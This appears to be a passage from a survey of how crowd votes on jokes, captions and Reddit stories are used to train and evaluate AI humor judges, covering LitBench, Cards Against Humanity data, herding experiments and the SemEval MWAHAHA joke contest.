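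The workers scored 95% on one kind of pair and 59% on the other. The easy pairs were probably those that included an answer to a different prompt, since people can see that it doesn't fit. It fits this reading that the workers did about equally well on the four-option and three-option questions (68% and 67%), even though the four-option questions had one more mismatched answer. They scored only 54.5% when judging whether a single answer was funny.

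If that is right, the workers chose the site's favorite over an answer with no votes only 59% of the time, far below the 92% estimated from the ratings that Sakabe and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that those researchers chose prompts with very popular winners, which had at least 100 votes each on Bokete. A typical Oogiri Sogo winner gets ten votes, from fewer than one in five voters.

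Differences in taste are another likely reason, and Murakami and colleagues suggest that the workers and the site's users come from different populations. Regulars also cast many of the site's votes. The follow-up study includes 57,751 votes from 276 active users, at least 37% of all the votes on these prompts. Hiding the counts prevents herding, but a model trained on these votes would still learn the regulars' taste, which isn't necessarily typical of the Japanese public.

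Averaged over the five tasks, Claude Opus 4 matched the workers at 68.7% and GPT-5 scored 67.6%, while guessing would score about 42%. On the hard pairs, Claude scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 65%. With only 100 questions per task, even Claude's 11-point lead over the workers could be due to chance.

The researchers then gave the models measurements of each answer, such as its length and its score for perspective shift. GPT-5 improved to 70.7% when told to use them only when unsure. Weaker models tended to choose whichever answer was shortest. A rule that describes the average winner can therefore make a judge worse if the judge applies it too rigidly.

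### Groups of voters with different tastes

Oogiri Sogo's records, unlike the New Yorker's, keep the same user ID for each voter across contests. In *Who Laughs with Whom?*, Murakami and colleagues used these IDs to look for groups with different tastes. They took the 276 users who had cast at least 100 votes and recorded which answers each had chosen. They gave less weight to popular answers, because a shared liking for a less popular answer reveals more about taste. A clustering algorithm then sorted the users into seven groups.

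To describe each group's taste, the researchers used 45 measures of language, such as length and politeness, and 11 types of humor, such as parody and dark jokes. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a group gave more votes to a short, dark answer than to a long parody, "short" and "dark" each counted as beating both "long" and "parody". The researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model to these results to give each feature a score for that group.

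The groups had distinct preferences, and AI judges' choices could resemble those of particular groups. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each picked the funniest answer to every prompt. The researchers also asked them to judge as a man or woman aged 20, 45 or 65, and these personas could move a model's choices toward those of a specific group. Personas did little to help GPT-4o predict the New Yorker crowd's preferences, but that crowd's ranking averages many tastes, and a persona may be better suited to imitating one of them.

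The seven groups may partly reflect when users were active, as well as their taste. Two users active in different years would have voted on different prompts, so they would have no choices in common even if they found the same things funny, and the algorithm could put them in separate groups. Comparing users only on prompts where both had voted would reduce this problem.

The feature scores also need a test on new votes, because the researchers used the same votes to form the groups and to describe them. Even random groups would show some differences. If the groups reflect lasting tastes, each group's scores should predict its members' votes on prompts left out of the analysis better than another group's scores do.

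## Votes gathered for other purposes: Reddit jokes, Reddit stories and a card game

Caption and oogiri voters know they are judging a contest, but many other votes on creative work come from people browsing a website or playing a game. On Reddit, a large discussion site, users vote posts up or down, and the site uses the totals to decide which posts to show more people. The online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game, records which card each player finds funniest. Researchers use these votes because they are free and plentiful. Weller and Seppi (2019), in *Humor Detection*, knew of no comparable source of rated jokes in any language other than English.

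However, a vote total also depends on when a post appeared, how many people saw it, whether they already knew the joke, and what that community tends to like.

### Turning upvotes into labels

For two months in 2019, Weller and Seppi ran a program that collected new jokes from Reddit's joke forum, r/Jokes, every hour and updated the scores of those it already had. They called a joke funny if it had at least 200 upvotes, which gave them 2,025 funny jokes and 13,884 unfunny ones. This label is crude because it groups together jokes with very different scores. A pun about a man who dreams he is a muffler and wakes up exhausted has 276 upvotes, and a joke about an uncle who kills a spider with his niece's phone has 28,315, but both count as funny. A joke that 150 people liked counts as unfunny, as does one that nobody opened.

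The researchers trained BERT, an early Google language model, to predict the label, and tested it on equal numbers of funny and unfunny jokes. They also asked 199 crowd workers whether they found the jokes humorous and took the majority answer for each joke.

| Text shown | BERT's accuracy | People's agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Setup only | 66.1% | 49.3% |
| Punchline only | 69.2% | 59.2% |
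| Whole joke | 72.4% | 66.3% |

Weller and Seppi suggest that BERT learned the particular taste of r/Jokes users. As with the caption experts, the comparison is a little unfair to the crowd workers, who weren't trying to predict the votes. (The paper's text also describes the 66.3% as the share of jokes that people found humorous, which is a different quantity.)

The first row suggests that BERT also learned things other than humor. A setup isn't funny yet, and people who saw only the setup did no better than chance, but BERT got most of its advantage over chance from the setup alone. On r/Jokes the setup is often the title, which users see as they scroll, so it probably affects how many of them open the joke. Reposting could also help BERT. Old jokes return in slightly different words, and if one version is in the training set and another in the test set, BERT can use the score it memorized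 for the first to predict the second. When Tikhonov and Ivanov used Reddit jokes, they tried to keep near-duplicates from being split between the training and test sets.

Weller and Seppi (2020) later released 573,335 jokes from 2008 to 2019 in *The rJokes Dataset*. Half of the jokes score 5 or less and 90% score 103 or less, while the most popular scores 136,353. The researchers therefore had models predict the logarithm of the score. On that scale, the step from a score of 5 to 20 is as large as the step from 25,000 to 100,000, and the difference between 100,000 and 110,000 is very small.

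They also dropped all jokes from before 2016, when the forum was much smaller, which left 432,457 jokes. The top joke of 2008 has only 26 upvotes, a score that reflects the size of the audience more than the quality of the joke. The cutoff did not correct for the hour or day of posting, or for the news. Donald Trump was the forum's most mentioned name in every year from 2016 to 2019, and the same joke about one week's headlines may do badly a month later.

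The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual log scores. Its typical error was 1.6 on the log scale, or a factor of five, so a joke predicted to get 20 upvotes could easily get 4 or 100. If the scores follow bell curves, the model would rank two randomly chosen jokes correctly about 65% of the time.

Spangher and colleagues reached 76% on Reddit jokes with a newer model, but they tested it only on jokes of at least 200 characters. Of 383,786 different jokes, 48,802 were that long. Their result may not apply to one-liners, which give a model less text to use.

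Researchers still use these upvotes to train humor scorers, as in *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025). But some upvoted jokes would fail elsewhere. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a collection that includes 150 highly upvoted topical jokes from the forum. Its compilers had to remove jokes that made sense only to readers who knew they came from Reddit.

### LitBench: pairs of stories with the same prompt

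On another Reddit forum, r/WritingPrompts, one user posts an idea for a story and others reply with their versions. Because the stories share a prompt, they are easier to compare than unrelated jokes. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, turned the upvotes into preference pairs as follows:

1. Remove stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.
2. Pair two stories only if the less popular one has at least 25% fewer upvotes.
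3. Keep the pair only if the more popular story is also the newer one.
4. Remove pairs until the longer story wins about as often as the shorter one.

The third step corrects for timing. If a story posted at nine o'clock has more votes than one posted at noon, readers may have preferred it, or it may just have had three more hours to collect votes. Extra time can't explain a lead for the later story. The fourth step was necessary because the longer story had won 65% of the pairs, so a model could have scored well by counting words.

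This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onward. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories were dry or confusing, but bad grammar rarely distinguished them from the winners.

The 25% rule is far weaker than the three-deviation rule for New Yorker captions. Under it, a story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10. If 24 people each chose at random between two equally good stories, they would split 14 to 10 or more unevenly more than half the time. Many losing stories have close to 10 upvotes, so when the winner's count is also low, the label may be little better than chance.

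Even so, training on the pairs helped. A reward model built on Llama, an open model with 8 billion weights, reached 78% ranking accuracy, while a Llama model of the same size scored 58% without training on the votes. Among the LLM judges not trained on the votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, and GPT-4.1 scored 70%. With 2,480 test pairs, the five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. These judges date from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. The test is still in use, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026), which presents each pair in both orders because a judge may favor whichever story comes first.

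Fein and colleagues also trained judges that answer A or B instead of giving a score. The best of these did about as well as the reward model, but accuracy fell to 72% when the judge had to write its reasons first. The researchers think the written reasoning adds noise. It may also matter that GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasons used in training, so the judge may have learned some of GPT-4.1's preferences along with those of the forum's users.

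To test their corrections, the researchers trained a smaller reward model on less carefully chosen pairs. Without the timing rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length correction, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly tended to score longer stories higher. Those training sets had 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, so more data did not make up for the biases. However, the test pairs had gone through the same corrections as the main training set, which gave a model trained on that set an advantage, so the experiment doesn't prove that the corrected labels are closer to what readers enjoy.

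Fein and colleagues also asked people, which is a better check. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers preferred the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

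People confirmed the reward model's choices, but only weakly. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, since their scores are nearly five standard deviations apart if the reward model's scores follow a bell curve. There were only 40 pairs, so the true preference for the favorite could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to the mid-sixties in percent. The result may be weak because stories by the same AI model differ less from one another than stories by different Reddit users. The workers may also have had different tastes from the forum's members. A developer using best-of-N would probably gain even less than this result suggests, because the alternative to the best story is a typical one, not the worst.

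### Predicting the winning card

Researchers who use upvotes don't know how many people saw each post, and LitBench's corrections can't solve that problem. *Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) avoids it by using 298,955 rounds of Cards Against Humanity. In each round, the website shows one player a prompt card, such as "TSA guidelines now prohibit ___ on airplanes", and ten punchline cards, such as "Goblins", and the player picks the funniest. The record includes the nine losing cards, so researchers can calculate how often each card wins when players see it. Herding isn't a concern either if players choose without seeing earlier picks, as the description suggests.

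The researchers tried to predict the player's choice from different kinds of information:

| Information used | Winning cards predicted |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 10% |
| The punchline card's past win rate | 20.7% |
| The past win rate of that punchline with that prompt | 15.6% |
| A model given the punchline's text | 20.4% |
| A model given the punchline and the prompt | 20.4% |
| The same model, also given the cards' order on the screen | 21.1% |

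A card's past win rate therefore predicted the winner as well as a model given the text of both cards. But when one winning card and one losing card are picked at random, the winner has the higher past win rate only about 64% of the time.

A model given only the prompt scored 9.9%, but it could only guess, because all ten punchlines share the same prompt. Adding the prompt to the punchline didn't improve the predictions, which is better evidence that the prompt mattered little.

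The game's design explains some of this. The same punchline card has to work with many prompts, and short, crude punchlines often won whatever the prompt was. The cards "Being seen reading Infinite Jest" and "The significance of eyes in King Lear" rarely won.

The other reason is that the data contain little information about combinations. The average punchline appeared 1,149 times, but the average combination that appeared at all appeared only about three times. Three showings are too few to tell whether a joke works, so the model would have to understand the joke, and the models in this study were not very good at that. Still, the prompt clearly mattered in some cases. For example, "Dying" won much more often than usual as the answer to "What makes life worth living?"

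Much of the models' success also came from memorizing particular cards. When Ofer and Shahaf tested a model on punchlines that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 14.6%. That figure is more relevant for judging AI-written jokes, which will usually be new.

Stronger language models still predict players' choices less accurately than the cards' past popularity does. *Cards Against LLMs* tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,947 rounds from 2023 to 2025. They matched the player's choice in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 19.1% for predictions based on popularity. The models can identify how a punchline fits a prompt, but they were not trained on the players' choices. Four of the five picked bodily humor in 31% to 40% of rounds, while players picked it in 21%. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored whichever card was listed third.

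Only one player judged each round, so we don't know how high a score is possible. If a second player would make the same choice as the first only a quarter of the time, 20% is already close to the limit. Showing the same ten cards to many players would let us estimate that limit.

Ofer and Shahaf warn against using the data to train models for real applications because many of the cards are offensive. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor crude jokes about vulnerable groups, which win in this game but would be inappropriate for a general-purpose chatbot.

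### How early votes change later ones

Reddit shows vote totals and moves popular posts up the page, so herding could affect its votes in two ways. The best evidence that herding changes what becomes popular comes from a music experiment. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the song and band names, while the others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

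The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Each world started with zero downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. The same songs therefore competed eight times before similar audiences, which never happens in a real market.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), and both grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity, much as Reddit does with posts. The best songs, as measured by the group without counts, rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

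*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A large gap in votes is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in quality than it seems. A very good story will usually beat a very bad one, but herding can also create a large gap between two stories of similar quality, and that pair would easily pass LitBench's 25% rule.

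Two later experiments measured the effect of a single vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site they could not name. According to MIT News, they randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, so differences in quality could not explain the results. An artificial upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no comparable lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it.

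Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, a program found the newest post every two minutes for five months and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and the chance of reaching 2,000 by about 25%, while a downvote lowered the final score by 5%. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that the experiment covered 93,019 posts and adds a second experiment with 128,316 comments.

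The smaller effect on Reddit is surprising because an extra vote there could change both the number readers saw and the post's position. The site in the first experiment sorted comments only by time, so an extra vote could change only the number. However, the program sometimes waited up to an hour before voting on Reddit, and by then some posts would have had enough real votes for one more to matter less.

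An 11% increase is only 0.1 on the log scale that Weller and Seppi used, far smaller than their best model's typical error of 1.6. But the experiment changed only one vote, and many early votes on a real post may depend on who happens to be online. The 11% is also an average, and the increased chance of reaching 2,000 suggests that a few posts gained a great deal from the extra vote, while most may have gained almost nothing.

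### The effect of the author's name

Readers' beliefs about the author can also change their ratings. In a 2026 study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults rate short stories. Il Foglio covered the study in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each person read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and this was sometimes false.

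Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher on average for quality and for how absorbing they were, but they rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. The second finding is more secure because the same stories appeared with both labels. The first depends on only three stories of each kind, and other human stories might have done better.

Readers also marked down writing they believed was by AI in a larger set of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). This bias was very hard to prevent. Replacing the readers with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help, because *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) finds that language models have a similar bias.

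Reddit users normally see only a writer's username, but they can recognize a favorite writer or suspect that a chatbot wrote the story. All of LitBench's test pairs date from 2023 or later, when ChatGPT was widely available. If readers voted down stories that looked machine-written, a reward model trained on such votes could learn to penalize that style even in stories written by people.

### Correcting the votes

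LitBench's timing rule removes the advantage earlier stories get from having more time to collect votes, but it doesn't account for later stories that arrived just as the prompt reached a larger audience. It also discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those where readers did prefer it. r/Jokes has no shared prompts, so researchers could compare jokes posted within the same hour. That would make the audiences more alike, but luck in the first few votes would still affect the scores.

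The length correction has a similar drawback. If readers like longer stories because more happens in them, making long and short stories win equally often removes a real preference along with the bias.

Correcting for visibility requires a record of what each voter saw. The card game provides one, though players slightly prefer cards near the center of the screen. A developer can correct for this preference by giving the model each card's position during training, then using the same position for every joke when scoring new ones. For Reddit, a researcher would need the number of views for each post, which the public vote totals don't include.

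Herding is harder to remove after the fact. The random-vote experiments estimate its average effect, but they don't identify which posts were lucky. Reposts might help, because if the same joke got 12 upvotes one month and 4,000 another, the difference can't come from the wording. Comparing many such cases would show roughly how much of a score depends on circumstances. The estimate would be imperfect, since some readers downvote a repost just because they have seen it before.

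The most complete check is to show the pieces to new readers in random order, without vote counts or author names. This removes most of the biases above, but it costs money, so the samples are usually small. The new readers are also a different audience, so their disagreement with Reddit may reflect taste rather than errors in the labels. Tastes can differ greatly between audiences. A judge that Tikhonov and Ivanov trained on Reddit votes did well on other Reddit jokes but was close to guessing when it predicted the choices of two other audiences.

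## Head-to-head joke contests in English, Spanish and Chinese

Tikhonov and Ivanov built that judge for MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), a 2026 contest in SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Computer programs wrote the jokes, and people picked the funnier of two shown side by side. This avoided the unequal visibility that distorts Reddit's vote totals.

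Tikhonov and Ivanov shared first place in English and Chinese. They argue that AI models can now write plenty of plausible jokes and that the hard part is picking the one an audience will like. The contest result only weakly supports this, because a program that used one simple prompt also shared first place.

### The jokes and the voters

SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) describes the main part of the contest, in which programs wrote jokes that either responded to a news headline or contained two given words that rarely appear together. The organizers chose these constraints to make it hard to reuse jokes from the web. In another part, held only in English, programs wrote captions of up to 20 words for GIFs. According to SemEval's second call for participation, one version supplied only the GIF and the other added a starting prompt.

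The rare words mattered very little because few prompts included them. Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that 275 of the 300 test prompts in each language had only a headline, 24 had a headline and two rare words, and one had only the two words. Given the headline "How the EU botched its attempt to regulate AI", a model they tried answered that the robot uprising was on hold because "the killbots have to click Accept All Cookies before firing".

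Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams submitted systems and that the organizers supplied no votes to train on. Anyone on the internet except the contestants could vote, and the organizers also paid raters from Prolific to vote. Chiruzzo (2026) announced in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* that voting would run until February 21, with the leaderboard hidden until then.

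Only programs competed, so a high rating means that voters preferred a program's jokes to those of other programs. It doesn't show how the jokes would do against a person's. (*HumorRank* reuses the 300 English prompts for its AI-judged leaderboard.)

### How votes become an Elo-style rating

Elo ratings come from chess. They turn the difference between two ratings, RA and RB, into the chance that A beats B:

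P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one point on the Bradley-Terry scale equal to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The organizers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, according to the MWAHAHA results page, rather than updating ratings after each contest as in chess. In chess, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more after an unexpected win. If at most 32 points can change hands, a player gains 16 for beating an equal and 29 for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher. Because the points exchanged depend on the players' ratings at the time, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for players who improve over time, but not for a fixed set of jokes.

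The organizers calculated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates every rating. After many draws, the middle 95% of a system's ratings form its confidence interval. One Spanish system in the trial round had a rating of 340 and an interval from −1445 to 455, according to the organizers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025). It had probably won so few votes that some of the redrawn sets contained none of its wins. The formula has no lowest rating for a system that always loses, so its rating in those sets would have fallen sharply.

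A system's rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole interval lies above its own, so a less certain rating can improve a system's rank. In the English trial, a system rated 1020 ranked second while one rated 1021 ranked fourth, because the lower-rated system had a wider interval that overlapped with those of more rivals.

### A simple prompt shares first place

The organizers entered a baseline, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts. When the contestant ברזל (2026) asked in *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* whether it held an official place, Castro replied that it did. The final ratings for text jokes, as Šuppa and colleagues print them, include these:

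| System | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash baseline | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| Highest rating of any system | 1081 | 1182 | 1120 |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 of 33 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 21 |

Ratings can't be compared across languages, because each scale is relative to the systems that competed in that language.

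Castro and colleagues write that the baseline tied for first in every part of the contest and that most elaborate systems only marginally surpassed it. The second claim overstates how well those systems did on the three leaderboards, where no system had a higher rating than the baseline in English, one did in Spanish, and five did in Chinese.

Tikhonov and Ivanov report rating intervals of 1009 to 1064 in English, 1053 to 1121 in Spanish and 1031 to 1127 in Chinese. Their English interval lies below the baseline's rating of 1081, but the two systems share first place because their intervals overlap, which is a lenient test for a tie. If the baseline's interval is equally wide, the 40-point gap is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A gap of that size means voters would prefer the baseline's joke about 56% of the time.

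The width of an interval can also be used to estimate roughly how many votes a system received. If most matchups were close, Tikhonov and Ivanov's intervals correspond to about 600 votes on their jokes in English, 400 in Spanish and 200 in Chinese. The organizers' rule would separate two systems 40 points apart only if each interval extended no more than 20 points either side of the rating, which takes about 1,200 votes per system. Many of the ties at the top may therefore result from too few votes.

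Results also changed a lot between the two rounds. In the English trial, an entry named insa_abbas was rated 1282 and the baseline 1096, which means the entry would beat the baseline 74% of the time. In the final, what appears to be the same team's system was rated 1080, one point below the baseline. The prompts were different, and the team's system or the baseline may have changed. The organizers had also kept only each team's highest-rated submission from the trial, which favors lucky submissions. Contestants may also have voted in the trial, since Chiruzzo's notice bars them from voting only "in this phase".

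### Fifty candidates and 17 features

Tikhonov and Ivanov's system is a form of best-of-N. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 list associations with the prompt, expand and refine them, and combine them into a total of 50 jokes. The instructions also draw out less probable answers, so that the jokes vary more.
2. The system discards jokes that break the contest's rules. It groups near-duplicates and keeps the most central joke in each group.
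3. A language model compares two of the remaining jokes on 17 features, such as "Clear Punchline", "Economy of Words" and "Dark Humor". For each feature it gives a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the first joke fits better and 0 that the second does.
4. A regression, which is a formula with one weight per feature, turns these numbers into a prediction of which joke people would prefer.
5. After many such comparisons, a Bradley-Terry or Elo-style fit ranks all the jokes, and the system submits the top one.

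Fifty jokes form 1,225 pairs, but a few hundred well-chosen comparisons can be enough for a good ranking.

The features came from pairs of jokes that people had already compared. A language model wrote 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed, several thousand in all. The researchers grouped similar descriptions, dropped the small groups and merged overlapping ones until 17 features were left. The votes determine how much each feature counts. The regression drops features that add little and keeps the remaining weights small, so it has far too few weights to memorize individual jokes, which the card-game models did.

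The feature scores are still a language model's subjective ratings. In one example, the first joke is about a person who knows all the digits of pi but forgets their order, and the second is about a friend with an "irrational" fear of pi. The model gave the second joke full credit for wordplay and the first full credit for natural dialogue, which seems right. But it scored "Economy of Words" at 0.05, almost entirely in favor of the second joke, although both jokes are 17 words long.

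### Accuracy on three audiences

The researchers tested the regression on three sets of votes. The first came from Reddit's joke forum. The second came from paid raters, recruited through the company Scale.AI, who had judged a mix of human and AI jokes for an earlier project. The third contains 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions on Humor Arena, the researchers' own website for comparing AI-written one-liners. Voters there could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", but the researchers left those answers out of training. This makes the labels cleaner but discards the only votes that show whether either joke was any good.

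Each column of the table shows ranking accuracy on one audience's choices:

| Judge | Reddit | Paid raters | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Trained on paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Trained on Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| Trained on the same audience, scoring each joke separately | 63% | 58% | 45% |
| LLM judge without features or training | 41% | 32% | 37% |

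The first three judges compare the two jokes directly. To test one of them on its own audience, the researchers used cross-validation. They trained it on nine-tenths of the pairs, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every pair.

Tikhonov and Ivanov do not give the number of pairs for Reddit or the paid raters, so the margins of error for those columns are unknown. For Humor Arena, the standard error of the 77% would be only about 1.2 points even if half of the comparisons had ended in ties. The Reddit figure is higher than Spangher and colleagues' 76%, but the two studies used different pairs, and Tikhonov and Ivanov's may have been easier.

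The bottom row is strange because all three scores are well below chance. If the LLM judge's taste really were the opposite of all three audiences', the researchers could reverse its choices and it would score 59%, 68% and 63%. It would then predict the paid raters' choices better than the regression trained on them.

A more likely explanation is a problem with the scoring. Those reversed figures are typical for an untrained LLM judge, so the labels may have been switched. Or the judge may have declined to pick a winner in many pairs, with each of these counted as an error. If it was right 60% of the time when it chose, it must have declined in 32% of the Reddit pairs, 47% of the paid raters' pairs and 38% of the Humor Arena pairs.

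The fourth row somewhat supports the second explanation. On Humor Arena, even a judge trained on that audience's votes had 45% accuracy, which is too far below 50% to be chance with that many pairs. A judge that scores jokes separately will sometimes give two jokes the same score, and counting those ties as errors would lower its accuracy. If so, part of the advantage of comparing jokes directly could come from how the researchers treated ties.

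The low figures are therefore a poor baseline. The LLM judge also had neither the features nor any training on votes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Training a language model directly on the same pairs would show whether the features help.

### Why the Reddit judge does not transfer

The judge trained on paid raters did better on Reddit (72%) than on its own raters (64%). This could happen if the Reddit pairs are easier or the paid raters disagree more among themselves. The fairest comparison is therefore down a column of the table, where the test stays the same. In every column, the judge trained on that audience did best. But on the paid raters, the Humor Arena judge came within three points of the judge trained on them, while the Reddit judge did little better than guessing.

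Transfer can work in only one direction when two audiences share some preferences but not others. Suppose that popular jokes on Reddit tend to be dark and have a clear punchline, and that the Reddit judge gives most of its weight to darkness. Suppose also that paid raters care only about the punchline. Their judge would do well on Reddit, because clear punchlines also tend to win there, but the Reddit judge would fail on the paid raters' choices. This example is hypothetical, but Tikhonov and Ivanov found that the regression kept "Clear Punchline" and "Subverting Expectations" for all three audiences, while other features mattered only to some.

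Their paper is titled "Humor Is an Audience", but the table can't show that the audience made the difference, because the jokes changed along with the voters. Forum users posted the Reddit jokes, while all of the Humor Arena jokes were AI-written one-liners. A feature that separates good Reddit jokes from bad ones may hardly vary among one-liners from similar models. Asking Reddit users to vote on the Humor Arena jokes would separate the two explanations.

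### Whether selection is the bottleneck

For the contest, Tikhonov and Ivanov used the judge trained on Humor Arena because they could not use the trial votes. That judge scored 61% on each of the other two audiences. If it did equally well on the contest's voters, and if both the jokes' funniness and the judge's scores follow bell curves, the joke it scored highest out of 50 would be about 0.8 standard deviations funnier than a typical candidate. A perfect judge's pick would be about 2.2 standard deviations funnier, so by this estimate better selection could improve the jokes a lot.

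But the gain depends on how much the candidates differ. If all 50 jokes about a headline are about equally funny, even a perfect judge gains little by picking the best one. Judges are also less accurate on close pairs, as the narrow-gap tests on New Yorker captions showed, so 61% may be too optimistic for jokes that strong models wrote for the same prompt.

The contest result doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the entry differed from the baseline in its models and in how it wrote and chose jokes. The limited evidence counts slightly against the claim, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper kind of model than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, got a higher English rating than the entry without choosing from a pool of 50. The judge may have added little, or the multi-step writing process may have made the jokes worse and selection only partly offset this.

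Other teams reached the same rank in English with different methods. Abbas and Abdul Rauf (2026), in *SLPGJFWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, concentrated on generation, fine-tuning a model on AI-written jokes and jokes selected by people. Their system was rated 1080. Bubus, Soyal and colleagues (2026), in *XplaiNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, based their prompts on benign violation theory, which holds that a joke breaks a norm in a way that feels harmless. An LLM judge with several personas then ranked the jokes. Their system was rated 1079.

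BAHAHA is a more direct comparison, because people helped choose its jokes. The system, described in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026), generated up to 50 candidates per prompt in 15 styles inspired by comedians. A smaller model, trained on ratings from the joke-writing model rather than audience votes, ranked the candidates. The final choice combined this ranking with human judgment. BAHAHA came second in Chinese, behind eight systems tied for first, and fifth in both GIF tasks. If selection were the main obstacle, human help should have been an advantage. However, the people choosing may not have shared the voters' taste, and the candidates may have been weaker to begin with.

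RAGthoven, the system that Šuppa and colleagues built, selects from a smaller pool. For the contest, it ran four prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the model plans the joke using four examples retrieved from a collection of 98 jokes, and in the second it writes 12 candidates. In the third, it criticizes them and adds one or two revised versions. In the last, it scores the jokes on surprise, harmlessness, concreteness, the punch of the final clause, and compliance with the rules. Given the words "hammer" and "laptop", the system wrote about tapping a frozen laptop, which now "flinches every time I walk into the room".

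The researchers read the output of successive versions and saw clear improvements after they raised the number of candidates from 4 to 12 and after they added the retrieved jokes. But they also changed models and prompts along the way, and did not use votes to measure the effect of each stage. They also built versions that could call the stages as tools for up to 36 rounds, but found these no better on 12 test prompts.

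Tikhonov and Ivanov have released their candidates and rankings, so other researchers could test the claim directly by showing voters the system's top choice next to a random joke from the same pool. About 200 votes, spread over many prompts, would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for the top choice. Comparing the random joke with the baseline's joke would measure the quality of the generation. A third comparison, using jokes that a separate group of people had picked from the pool, would show how much a better judge could improve the selection.

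### One English list for three languages

Tikhonov and Ivanov had the models write jokes directly in Spanish and Chinese, but kept the 17 features derived from English jokes. RAGthoven's planning and judging prompts were also in English, and its 98 jokes came mainly from English sources. Each system still beat the baseline in one language. Tikhonov and Ivanov's was 28 points above it in Chinese but 49 below in Spanish, while RAGthoven was 8 below in Chinese but 42 above in Spanish.

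So a system can compete in Chinese or Spanish with an English list of what makes jokes work. This doesn't show that English, Spanish and Chinese speakers share a sense of humor. The language models were trained on large amounts of Spanish and Chinese text and could supply local references and wordplay when they wrote the candidates. The list only affected the choice among those candidates, and a random choice might have done just as well. The labels are also very broad. "Universality" means that a reference will be widely understood, which a model could judge differently for an audience in Shanghai than for one in Chicago.

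The weights are more likely to differ between cultures than the list of features. Chinese and American voters could both notice wordplay and dark humor but like them to different degrees. The system used weights learned from English one-liners for everyone. Šuppa and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own judge, which may favor jokes built on an English pattern even when native speakers prefer others.

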